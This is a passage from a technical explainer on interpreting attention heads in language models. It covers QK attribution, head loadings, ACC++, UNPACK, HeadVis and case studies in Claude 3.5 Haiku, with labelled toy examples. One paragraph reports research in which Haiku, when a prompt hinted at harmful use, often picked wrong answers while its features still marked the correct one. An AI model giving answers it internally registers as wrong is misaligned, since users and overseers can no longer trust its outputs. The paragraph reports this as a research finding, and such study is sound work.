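The first sum runs over features f at the query position and the second over features g at the key position. The number in brackets is the pair's weight. A pair contributes to the score only if both features are active. The terms add up exactly to the score, so researchers can list them by size and read the descriptions of each pair's features side by side.

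The bias terms can also help explain an attention score. If a key feature has a large term with the query-side bias, the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues found such a head in GPT-2 small, which attends to square brackets from any later token, mainly because of a bias.

The weight of a pair depends on the parameters of the head and the SAE, so it is the same in every prompt, apart from the effects of normalisation and position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to study features without running any text through the model, multiplying each feature's decoder vector by the query and key weights of the next layer's heads. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, features influence attention most in the middle layers. But parameters alone can't show which features are active together in a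 particular prompt.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and "Tom", and an attention head at a later "Aunt" attends to both names. The active query-side features are "name expected", with an activation of 2, and "Aunt", with an activation of 1. At "Sally", the active key-side features are "first name", at 1.5, and "follows Aunt", at 1. At "Tom", only "first name" is active, also at 1.5.

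The pair "name expected" and "first name" has a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 at both names. The pair "Aunt" and "follows Aunt" has a weight of 2 and contributes 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, but only at "Sally". All other terms are zero.

| | "Sally" | "Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| "Name expected" with "first name" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Aunt" with "follows Aunt" | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 |

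Only the "Aunt" pair explains why the head attends more to "Sally" than to "Tom". The "first name" pair seems important if we look only at the score for "Sally", since it supplies 43% of the total, but it raises the score for "Tom" by the same amount. Without it, the scores would be 2 and 0, and the attention weights would still be 0.88 and 0.12. Without the "Aunt" pair, both scores would be 1.5 and the attention weights would be equal.

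The main limit of QK attribution is that it explains only attention scores, while the head copies information according to attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other positions.

The "first name" pair can still explain why the head attends more to names than to other words, though not why it attends more to one name than the other. Suppose the story also has 20 ordinary words with scores of 0. "Sally" then receives 57% of the attention, and removing the pair would lower this to 26%.

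For any two positions j and k, subtracting one list of terms from the other gives an exact answer, because

ln(A(i, j) / A(i, k)) = score(i, j) − score(i, k).

In the example, the difference of 2 comes entirely from the "Aunt" pair. But in a long text, a position's score can be compared with hundreds of others, and each comparison can give a different explanation. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so they have to look for them by hand.

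Competition of this kind occurs in real models. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, expanded attention scores into feature pairs in GPT-2 small and then examined their effect in the softmax. One head has an output feature that is active when "com" follows an earlier "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature.

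Friedman and colleagues call such a rival a distractor. Between 5% and 25% of the examples with a pattern like this also contained a distractor. They tested the effect directly in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text. On average, the output feature became less active as they added more copies.

The same problem would arise if we used QK attribution to explain how a head finds the right rhyme. In a long poem, the largest term might come from a feature that marks the end of a line. This would explain why the head attends to line endings, but not why it attends to one in particular.

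### Errors, distance and the number of pairs

Errors can account for a large part of a score, because an error on one side multiplies everything on the other. Suppose features supply 80% of what matters on both the query side and the key side, and errors supply the rest. Pairs of features account for only 64% of the score. The other 36% comes from pairs that include at least one error, and errors have no description.

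An SAE that reconstructs the residual stream well may still miss something a head depends on. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole vector accurately, but a head's query and key weights may use only a small part of it. One alternative Friedman and colleagues suggest is to train SAEs on the queries and keys.

Position causes a different difficulty. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, so Ge and colleagues could include it as one more term. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings instead, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The weight of a feature pair then depends on the distance between the two tokens:

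weight(f, g) = v_f · W_Qᵀ R(i − j) W_K v_g / √d,

where R is the rotation for that distance. In a simple two-dimensional case with a rotation of 20° per token, a pair with a weight of 2 at distance zero would have a weight of 1 at a distance of three tokens, since the cosine of 60° is one half.

Kamath and colleagues say they can extend QK attribution to such models, but distance then changes the weights of all the pairs instead of appearing as a feature with its own term. A head might attend to the end of the previous line partly because it is about eight tokens away, and a list of features would not show the effect of distance separately.

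The number of feature pairs also grows quickly. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 50-token prompt has 1,275 pairs of positions, counting each token's attention to itself, so each head has nearly 13 million feature pairs.

Friedman and colleagues had to search even more widely, because they wanted rules that describe a head across many texts. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features that promoted it most and, for each key feature, the 100 query features that matched it best. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. For most output features, about 100 pairs were enough to predict fairly well when the feature would be active, although the predictions were worse in later layers.

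### Which heads carry an edge?

For a single prompt, we can avoid most of this search if we know which heads carried the edges we care about. Kamath and colleagues calculate this with head loadings. Take a source feature s at position j and a target feature t in the next layer at position i. The part of the edge that head h carries is

loading_h(s → t) = a_s · a_t · (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) · A(i, j),

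where the value and output matrices and the attention weight A are those of head h. If the source has an activation of 2, the target has an activation of 1, the number in brackets is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.88, the loading is 0.88.

The part of the edge that passes through attention is the sum of the loadings over all the heads in the layer. The edge can also have a part that passes through the MLP and, if both features are at the same position, a part that stays in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues store the loadings separately, which makes cancellations between heads visible.

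To explain an edge, a researcher sorts the heads by loading and examines the feature pairs for the heads with the highest loadings. This works best when a few heads account for most of the edge, which isn't always the case. In one GPT-2 graph in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the attribution.

Head loadings and QK attributions are still separate calculations. The loading formula treats the attention weight from the original run as a constant, so a query feature that raised that weight gets no edge to the target in the graph, even though it appears in the head's list of feature pairs.

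### Putting features at every layer

The loading formula works only if the signal passes through at most one attention layer between the source and the target. But an edge in a transcoder graph can span many layers, and there are far too many possible routes between its two ends to list.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by "checkpointing" the signal, placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each edge then has only 12 loadings. The model may still use a chain of heads, but the graph shows it as a series of edges with features in between.

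They tried three ways to place the features:

- **Multi-token transcoders** replace the attention layers with trained features that can act across positions.
- **SAEs on attention outputs** add features after each attention layer and keep transcoders for the MLPs. Ge and colleagues had used a similar arrangement in GPT-2 small.
- **SAEs on the residual stream** describe the model's whole state at every layer.

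With multi-token transcoders or SAEs on attention outputs, reconstruction errors accumulated in the residual stream across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. Kamath and colleagues therefore chose SAEs on the residual stream. Each SAE starts from the model's actual state at its layer, so an error at one layer need not carry over to the next.

Without transcoders, the signal passes through the original MLPs, so attribution through them is no longer linear. Researchers have to estimate each feature's effect from a derivative.

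Suppose an MLP neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two features supply inputs of 0.8 and 0.4. The output is 0.2. The derivative is 1, which implies that removing the smaller feature would lower the output by 0.4, but the output can only fall by 0.2. If the same features supplied a total of 0.9 in another prompt, the derivative would be zero and neither feature would have an edge through this neuron. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions may be hard to interpret or apply only to one prompt.

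This would matter in a model like Gemma 2 9B, where Maar and colleagues found that late MLPs help determine when a rhyme takes effect. QK attribution could explain why the heads attend to the end of the first line, but the graph would describe the late MLPs' role less reliably than a good transcoder graph would.

Many SAEs keep only a fixed number of features at each position, such as 16 out of 32,768 in one set for the small open model Pythia-70M. Attribution graphs between SAEs can also be wrong because they usually assume that an intervention changes how active the kept features are, but not which features the SAE keeps. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on five pairs of SAEs in adjacent layers. Removing one feature changed which features the next SAE kept in 74% to 89% of cases.

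In the main pair of SAEs, the standard graph's predictions of the next layer's activations had a median error of 74% of the true change. Li reduced this to 12% by choosing the features again after predicting the change. This improved predictions of the SAE's features but worsened predictions of the model's output on a grammar task, so some of the sudden changes seem to exaggerate what happens in the model. The effect was much smaller in a pair of SAEs without a fixed number of features. Li studied models with at most 160 million parameters, so these figures may not apply to Haiku.

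### Looking for a chosen feature

Three methods from 2026 explain attention without a trained dictionary of features or a replacement model. One of them, contrastive covariance, finds the part of a head's queries and keys that represents a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match a query in this property with keys that don't, while keeping other properties the same. They multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, average the resulting tables within each group, and subtract:

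ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match].

Anything the two groups share cancels out. In the "Aunt" example, we could compare names that follow "Aunt" with names that don't. The "first name" match would cancel, and the "Aunt" match would remain.

Lee and colleagues then apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions and ranks them by strength. The number of strong pairs shows how many dimensions the property takes up, and the directions in those pairs show where queries and keys represent it.

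The first test of the method used single attention heads trained to match two known variables. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the head represented the variables in overlapping dimensions and the method no longer recovered the right numbers.

They also studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct. One group of heads picks out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. Another finds the box that contains a named object. They identified the relevant part of the keys and swapped it between two items, which moved attention from one to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. The category swaps didn't move all the attention, so those heads must also use information that the method missed.

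For the heads that find boxes, Lee and colleagues divided each attention score into a part for the object's identity, a part for its place in the order, and an unexplained remainder. They did this by splitting the query and leaving the key whole. If the identity and order parts overlap, the result also depends on which one the researchers separate first.

Contrastive covariance doesn't trace how earlier layers produced either part, and the researcher has to know what to look for. For example, a researcher studying rhyme could compare line endings that the next line must rhyme with to line endings that it doesn't have to rhyme with. But this would only help if the researcher had already guessed that the head distinguishes the two.

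### Explaining the attention weight itself

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal directly with the competition between positions. Their method, ACC++, is a refinement of an earlier one called attention-causal communication. It applies singular value decomposition to W_QK, so the score becomes

score(i, j) = Σ_k (xᵢ · u_k) σ_k (v_k · xⱼ).

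Each term has a query direction u_k, a key direction v_k and a strength σ_k. ACC++ also splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, so it can measure how much each component contributed in each direction. Such a contribution is called a signal.

To rank the signals, ACC++ gradually raises all the scores from zero to their actual values and adds up each signal's effect on the attention weight. At every step, the effect on the weight at position j is proportional to

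c(j) − Σ_m A(i, m) · c(m),

where c(m) is the signal's contribution to the score at position m. The second term is the average contribution over all positions, weighted by attention. A signal that raises every score equally therefore has no effect.

In the "Aunt" example, the same calculation gives the "first name" pair a share of zero, because that pair contributes 1.5 at both names. It gives the "Aunt" pair a share of 0.38, which is the whole difference between an attention weight of 0.88 and an even split. These shares match what happened when we removed each pair.

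ACC++ then removes the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. This threshold is usually 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head attended to all positions equally. The removed signals are the explanation. ACC++ can repeat this for earlier heads to build a circuit from a single run of the model. For models with rotary embeddings, it rotates the input vectors instead of changing W_QK, so it needs only one decomposition per head.

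ACC++ was tested on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. One task was indirect object identification, in which a model has to finish a sentence like "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Ann". The circuits ACC++ found overlapped with reference circuits from earlier research about as much as its predecessor's did, but they were much smaller. For this task in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Changing the selected signals also affected the model's answers more than changing random ones.

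Franco and colleagues had a language model read the texts where each signal was strongest and describe the signal. They then tested whether the description distinguished those texts from random ones. It did for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

ACC++ assumes that the singular directions correspond to meaningful features, and some evidence supports this. In a toy model from *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), a few directions accounted for the attention only when at least one of the relevant feature pairs was present. In Pythia, attention generally became more concentrated in a few directions during training. But a head's singular directions are at right angles to each other and features need not be, so one direction can mix several features.

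ACC++ also changes only one side of the match at a time, keeping the keys fixed when it looks for causes in the query and the query fixed when it looks for causes in the keys. It can identify an MLP that directed a head's attention, but it doesn't trace what made the MLP do so. For example, if an MLP detected that a line of verse was nearly over and this made a head attend to the rhyme, ACC++ could find the MLP but not the information the MLP used.

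### Passing credit through queries, keys and values

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that starts from the model's output instead of a chosen head. UNPACK divides a word's logit among the components that contributed to it, then passes each component's credit back to earlier components until it reaches the input tokens. At an attention head, credit can go to whatever shaped the value the head copied, the key it attended to, or the query that matched that key. The method needs only one run of the model and no extra training.

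Following only the keys leaves out a lot. Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on 100 prompts for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the name that the model has to repeat should receive the most credit. That name ranked first in 97% of prompts with the most successful version of UNPACK, but in only 21% when they changed that version to follow only the keys. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from queries, because queries and values were added together.

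UNPACK also recovered three links between types of head that earlier research had found in GPT-2 small, including whether each link ran through a query, key or value. The expected type of head appeared among the main contributors in at least 95% of cases. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each component influenced later attention in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Within each layer, these estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.86 with the damage caused by removing the influence.

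The way UNPACK divides credit among a head's query, key and value is partly arbitrary, because the three act jointly. Chen and colleagues give each a third of the credit.

UNPACK doesn't fully solve the problem of competition either. Its estimate of a component's influence ignores anything that raises all scores equally. But when it passes credit back through a key, it uses only the contributions to that position's score. If separate components had written the two key features at "Sally", the one that wrote "first name" would receive 43% of this credit, although it doesn't help the head choose "Sally" over "Tom".

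UNPACK uses the attention weights from the original run throughout its calculation. It therefore describes how information moved in that run, but can't predict where the heads would attend after an intervention. The number of possible paths also grows quickly with depth, so the method may discard weak paths that matter together. Chen and colleagues tested its circuits only on indirect object identification, where the prompts are short and researchers already knew which heads to expect.

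## What has QK attribution revealed about why heads attend?

The invented story about Aunt Sally and Tom simplifies a real test. Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution to several prompts for which earlier attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku had missed the main step. For most prompts, after using head loadings to identify the important heads, they also steered some of the features that directed those heads' attention. They steered only within the QK circuit, which changes where a head attends without directly changing what it copies.

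### Repeating a name

One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which a text contains A followed by B and the model predicts B when A appears again. An induction head does this by attending from the second A to the earlier B and copying it.

The fixed-attention graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the name's position to the "Sally" logit. The edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why a head at the second "Aunt" attended to it. The embedding of "Sally" contains no information about aunts, so another head must first have moved that information from the preceding word.

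Kamath and colleagues looked for both steps and found that most edges between the first "Aunt" and "Sally" run from an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. The same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. These heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" matching "title preceding name" features, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." The state at "Sally" then includes the information that the name is an aunt's.

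At the second "Aunt", a small group of heads attends to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test the more specific match, the researchers turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the important heads. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The general match on names wasn't enough to make Haiku repeat "Sally", even though it is the only name in the prompt.

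Heads can also add up several independent matches. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query match "token after Mary" features in the key, and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little. The query-side bias also interacts with features for names, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current word is.

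Kamath and colleagues left the effect of distance, which might favour the most recent of several aunts, for later work.

### Compensation between heads

To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to steer between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns more than halved the number needed, apparently because later heads otherwise make up for the steered ones.

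In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with outputs from other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer, which made up for part of the loss. Late MLPs, which normally push down the model's top prediction, also compensated by pushing it down less when the attention layer contributed less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same partial compensation for many individual heads in the later layers of models such as Pythia-1B.

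Backup heads are hard to find because they may do little until the main heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had documented three main heads and eight backups. Removing heads one at a time barely distinguished the backups from other heads, scoring 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's importance before and after removing the three main heads raised the score to 0.941.

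Some of what looks like repair may already be present before ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that many of the compensating components already counteract the main heads in the intact model. Removing a main head then weakens this counteraction, which partly offsets the removal even if no backup takes over. Kamath and colleagues don't report which heads changed in Haiku, or how, but because they froze only attention patterns, at least some of the compensation must depend on where other heads attend.

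It is risky to dismiss a head because removing it has no effect, since other heads may be compensating, as with the rhyme-gathering heads in Gemma-3-27B. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns gives a cleaner measure of what the chosen heads contribute, while letting those patterns change shows how well the model performs when the chosen heads are removed.

### Opposites and correct answers

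For the French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", the fixed-attention graph showed features for smallness leading to features for largeness. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carried these edges. When they suppressed "opposite" features in the heads' queries, Haiku predicted synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* traced an English version of the prompt in a GPT-2 model with sparse attention and reports that its results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues. In the GPT-2 model, however, the "opposite" features acted mainly through the keys.

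The prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". In the fixed-attention graph, "B" features at the label of that option had a direct edge to the "B" logit.

A fairly small group of heads carried the "B" edges. Their attention scores came largely from "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interacted with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers at any time. They also interacted with features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthened this tendency here.

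The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, from "1945" up to the start of the next answer. In two further experiments, they also added the features to option A or C. The effects on Haiku's answer supported their explanation.

The researchers then tried to find out how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In the graph, the "correct answer" features appeared to depend on features at the same token that represented 1945 as the end of the war, and on "end of World War 2" features in the question. But error nodes hid the inputs from other positions, so although QK attribution had explained how the model found the answer it had marked as correct, the researchers could not trace how it determined which answer to mark.

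The "correct answer" features don't always decide which option the model picks. In preliminary work, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option test, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt first suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, and they still raised its attention score. But a refusal feature in the query interacted negatively with "harm detection" features in the keys, which often lowered the right option's score below the wrong one's. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Finding this cause required examining the negative terms as well as the largest positive ones.

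The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* raises a more general objection, using prompts in which the options come before the question. A transformer can't send information back to earlier positions, so the features it computes at the options generally can't indicate which one is right. Yet three Llama 3 models scored at least 90% on selected tasks in this format. The heads that contributed most directly to their answers were nearly the same as when the question came first.

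This is a good reason to doubt that "correct answer" features are the whole explanation, at least in Llama. But the test compared lists of heads, not what directed their attention. The same head could match a "correct answer" feature in one format and something else in the other. Applying QK attribution to both formats could settle this.

### When attention makes the comparison

In the cases so far, attention selects a position and the head copies something useful from it. In another of Kamath and colleagues' cases, whether a head attends at all seems to determine the answer.

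Researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalled that bananas are yellow and compared this with the stated colour.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" led to features for false statements and then to one for "discordant statements". Both the "plausible" and the "discordant" features received strong input from the "banana" token, much of it from generic noun features. The inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but the differences did not explain the opposite answers.

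However, "concordance heads" carried the edges in the yellow case, and "discordance heads" carried them in the red case. The query contained features for the stated colour, and the key contained features for "banana". The yellow–banana pair raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and the red–banana pair did the reverse.

A made-up example shows why a graph with fixed attention can't represent this comparison. Suppose a concordance head can attend to "banana" or to one other position, which always has a score of 0. "Banana" has a score of 2 if the stated colour is yellow and −2 if it is red, so the attention weight on "banana" is 0.88 for yellow and 0.12 for red. If the head would write 1.0 unit of "plausible" from the "banana" features at full attention, it writes 0.88 units for yellow and 0.12 for red. The graph attributes all of this output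 to "banana", which is the same in both prompts. The colour causes the whole difference but has no edge through the head.

To test the explanation, the researchers used the yellow prompt and changed only the queries of these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect.

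Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear conflict is enough to reject it. The steering results don't identify the separate checks.

The same heads also seem to check sums. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether 18+5=23 and "No" when asked whether 18+6=23. From "23", the concordance heads attended more to the second number when the sum was right, and the discordance heads attended more to it when the sum was wrong. The query contained a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which raised the concordance heads' attention scores for "5" and lowered them for "6". Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum and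 then compared it with 23.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) describes heads with a similar role, called "consistency heads", in four small open models. These heads attend strongly when the digits of a calculated result match, or fail to match, those of the final answer. Patching a small subset of them improved the models' ability to detect arithmetic errors. In Haiku, the same heads are involved in two quite different kinds of statement, which suggests that they make a fairly general comparison. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out which properties the heads can compare.

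### From one prompt to many

All these explanations start from a particular prompt, and a head's role on one prompt may not be its general role. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe only what a head does on the prompt they studied. Earlier, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% had several unrelated roles. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the common practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it, and naming them after it. The resulting catalogue doesn't show how the heads are related, and each name covers only part of what a head may do.

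*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that shows how one head behaves across a broad range of text. A researcher picks a head, looks at the texts where it attends most strongly, and computes the feature pairs behind any particular link between two tokens. For the same link, the tool can also show which features the head copied and which it wrote. Most of the published cases come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the interface is open source. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that by June 2026 the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offered it for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

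### The poetry head

Luger and colleagues began with induction heads and found that those in Haiku's early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words across languages, the first items of two lists, or related terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes a similar division between heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy meanings.

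One of the looser heads works on poetry. In one example, a line ends with "gleam", which the tokenizer splits into two tokens. "Gleam" doesn't appear earlier in the text, so an ordinary induction head would have nothing to match. This head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

Luger and colleagues then examined the link from the second token of "gleam". The most important pair was a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copied simpler information, turning a feature for "the current token is a line break" into a feature for "say a line break".

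As with Aunt Sally, the head promotes whatever followed the earlier match. The only difference is that it matches a sound instead of a word. Earlier in the poem, an "ee" sound came before a line break, so when the sound appears again, the head promotes another line break.

The head therefore helps explain how the model recognises that a rhyme has completed the line, but not how the model chose "gleam". The rhyming word is already in the text when the head makes this match, and the head promotes a line break rather than a word. It could do the same in a poem that a person wrote. The heads that carry a rhyme in the Gemma models instead bring the sound to positions where it can affect words the model has yet to write.

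The match would be of little use for choosing a rhyme in advance. The query at "gleam" contains the right sound because the model has just processed a word with that sound. Early in the line, the model has no such word and still has to retrieve the sound. A head that finds the rhyme for a plan must therefore match on something else, such as the end of the previous line, unless another head has already supplied the sound.

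Still, the key feature is relevant to planning because it shows that Haiku's state at a line break includes the sound of the previous line. Lindsey and colleagues found the planned word "rabbit" at the same kind of position. A head that prepares a rhyme could in principle use the sound stored there, but the poetry head isn't evidence that any head does.

Even the explanation of how the line ends is incomplete. The query feature represents a sound *at the end of a line* and is active before the line break appears, so some earlier part of the model must have estimated that the line is about to end, perhaps from its rhythm or grammar. The head also attends to the same line break from the first token of "gleam", where it would write the same vector, scaled by its attention weight. A line break there would cut the word in half, so other components must outweigh this contribution.

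Luger and colleagues don't report suppressing the matching features or removing the head. The feature pair shows what raised the attention score in this example, but we don't know how much Haiku depends on the head to end its lines. Other heads might compensate for it, as they seemed to do with "Sally".

### Three heads that are harder to name

Anthropic researchers had already studied an early-layer head that attends from a line break to the previous one and, with help from heads that count characters, computes the length of the line. HeadVis showed that the head does at least two other things. In years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens, it attends from the second token to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776". It also often attends between parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

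Luger and colleagues checked whether these behaviours were separate by plotting the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. All three plots had distinct clusters for line breaks, years and words. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses rather than proof, but the clusters and the patterns in the text together made them fairly confident that the head has three unrelated roles.

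The behaviour with years also shows that an explanation can fit every example examined and still fail on new ones. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. QK attribution had given the expected pairs, a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, from which one would conclude that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Nothing in the attention patterns or the feature pairs had suggested the limit at 1986.

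The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions was broader in a different way. None of the texts where it attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question, and it also helped with classifying sentiment and with a dialogue between two speakers. In each example, the key contained a feature marking some content as relevant, the query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content, and the head copied that content.

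It is hard to tell whether the head has one role or many. Different features are active in each kind of text, and the feature for answering a multiple-choice question is never active with the one for marking sentiment. But the head's key weights map "correct answer" close to other features for relevant content, even though these features are almost unrelated in the residual stream. The same happens on the query side. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year were all about years.

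Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and the description "relevant content" is too vague to test. With a precise description, they could check every text for exceptions. Lee and colleagues had a related problem in their artificial task. Heads with enough dimensions split one researcher-defined variable into several independent parts, so the categories that seem natural to a researcher may not be the ones a head uses.

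A fourth head, in the middle layers, often attends between places, people and teams, and it tends to favor pairs that don't belong together. From "Madrid" it attends more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. From "Europe" it picks out Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

The head was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

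The head's weights help explain the result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head converts the country into a query and its cities into keys, the similarity is −0.47. For cities in other countries, it is close to zero. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the city from another country.

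The head's behavior on ordinary text was still hard to interpret, despite this clear result on artificial sentences. Some of the texts where the head attended strongly had nothing to do with places, and others listed places from the same region with no odd one out. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

QK attribution showed why the head attended to "a". The strongest feature pair matched an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features at "a", which the later head's key weights then read.

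Luger and colleagues checked this by changing the country. The attention weight on "a" was 0.87 with "Ivory Coast" in the text, 0.08 with "Zambia", and 0.10 with the Zambian capital, Lusaka. This fits same-set suppression. But the median for the other 51 African countries they tried was only 0.27, so a mismatch alone doesn't explain why "a" received so much more attention with "Ivory Coast" than with most other countries. They also examined one link between two tokens at a time, so they would have missed any rule that depended on competition with the rest of the text.

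Without the features, the link from "Ivory" to "a" would look like noise, because "a" mattered only for what an earlier head had stored there. Line breaks in poetry raise the same difficulty. A map of attention between tokens can show that a head attended to a line break, but not whether it picked up information about a rhyme, a planned word or just the end of the line.

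## Can attention be rebuilt from simpler parts?

QK attribution explains one attention head at a time, but a head may be the wrong unit. Haiku's line-width head has at least three unrelated roles, and Gemma-3-27B uses several heads to bring a single rhyme sound to the line break. If most heads have several roles or share a role with other heads, knowing which heads carried an edge won't tell us much about how the model moved the information. Some researchers have therefore replaced attention layers with trained substitutes made of simpler parts, as transcoders do for MLPs. Others have retrained the model itself so that its heads attend to fewer positions.

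### How behaviours can share heads

According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a layer performs more kinds of copying than it has heads, and each kind can use several heads at once. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls each kind of copying an attention unit.

In an invented example, a layer has two heads that both attend to the same two earlier positions. The model must copy the subject of a poem from position 1 and a rhyme sound from position 2, but each position contains both a subject and a sound. However, each head's OV circuit can copy the subject and the sound at different strengths, including negative ones.

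| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight of head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Attention weight of head 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Subject copied (2 × head 1 − 1 × head 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Sound copied (1.5 × head 2 − 0.5 × head 1) | 0 | 1 |

Together the heads copy the subject only from position 1 and the sound only from position 2. Anyone who studied head 1 alone would conclude that it blends the two positions. Removing head 2 would also mislead them, because the model would still copy the right subject but add 0.8 units of the wrong one.

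Two kinds of copying can be separated exactly when there are two heads. If there are more kinds than heads, the kinds interfere with one another, but this does little harm if few are active at once. He et al. cite an artificial case in which two heads share five attention units.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

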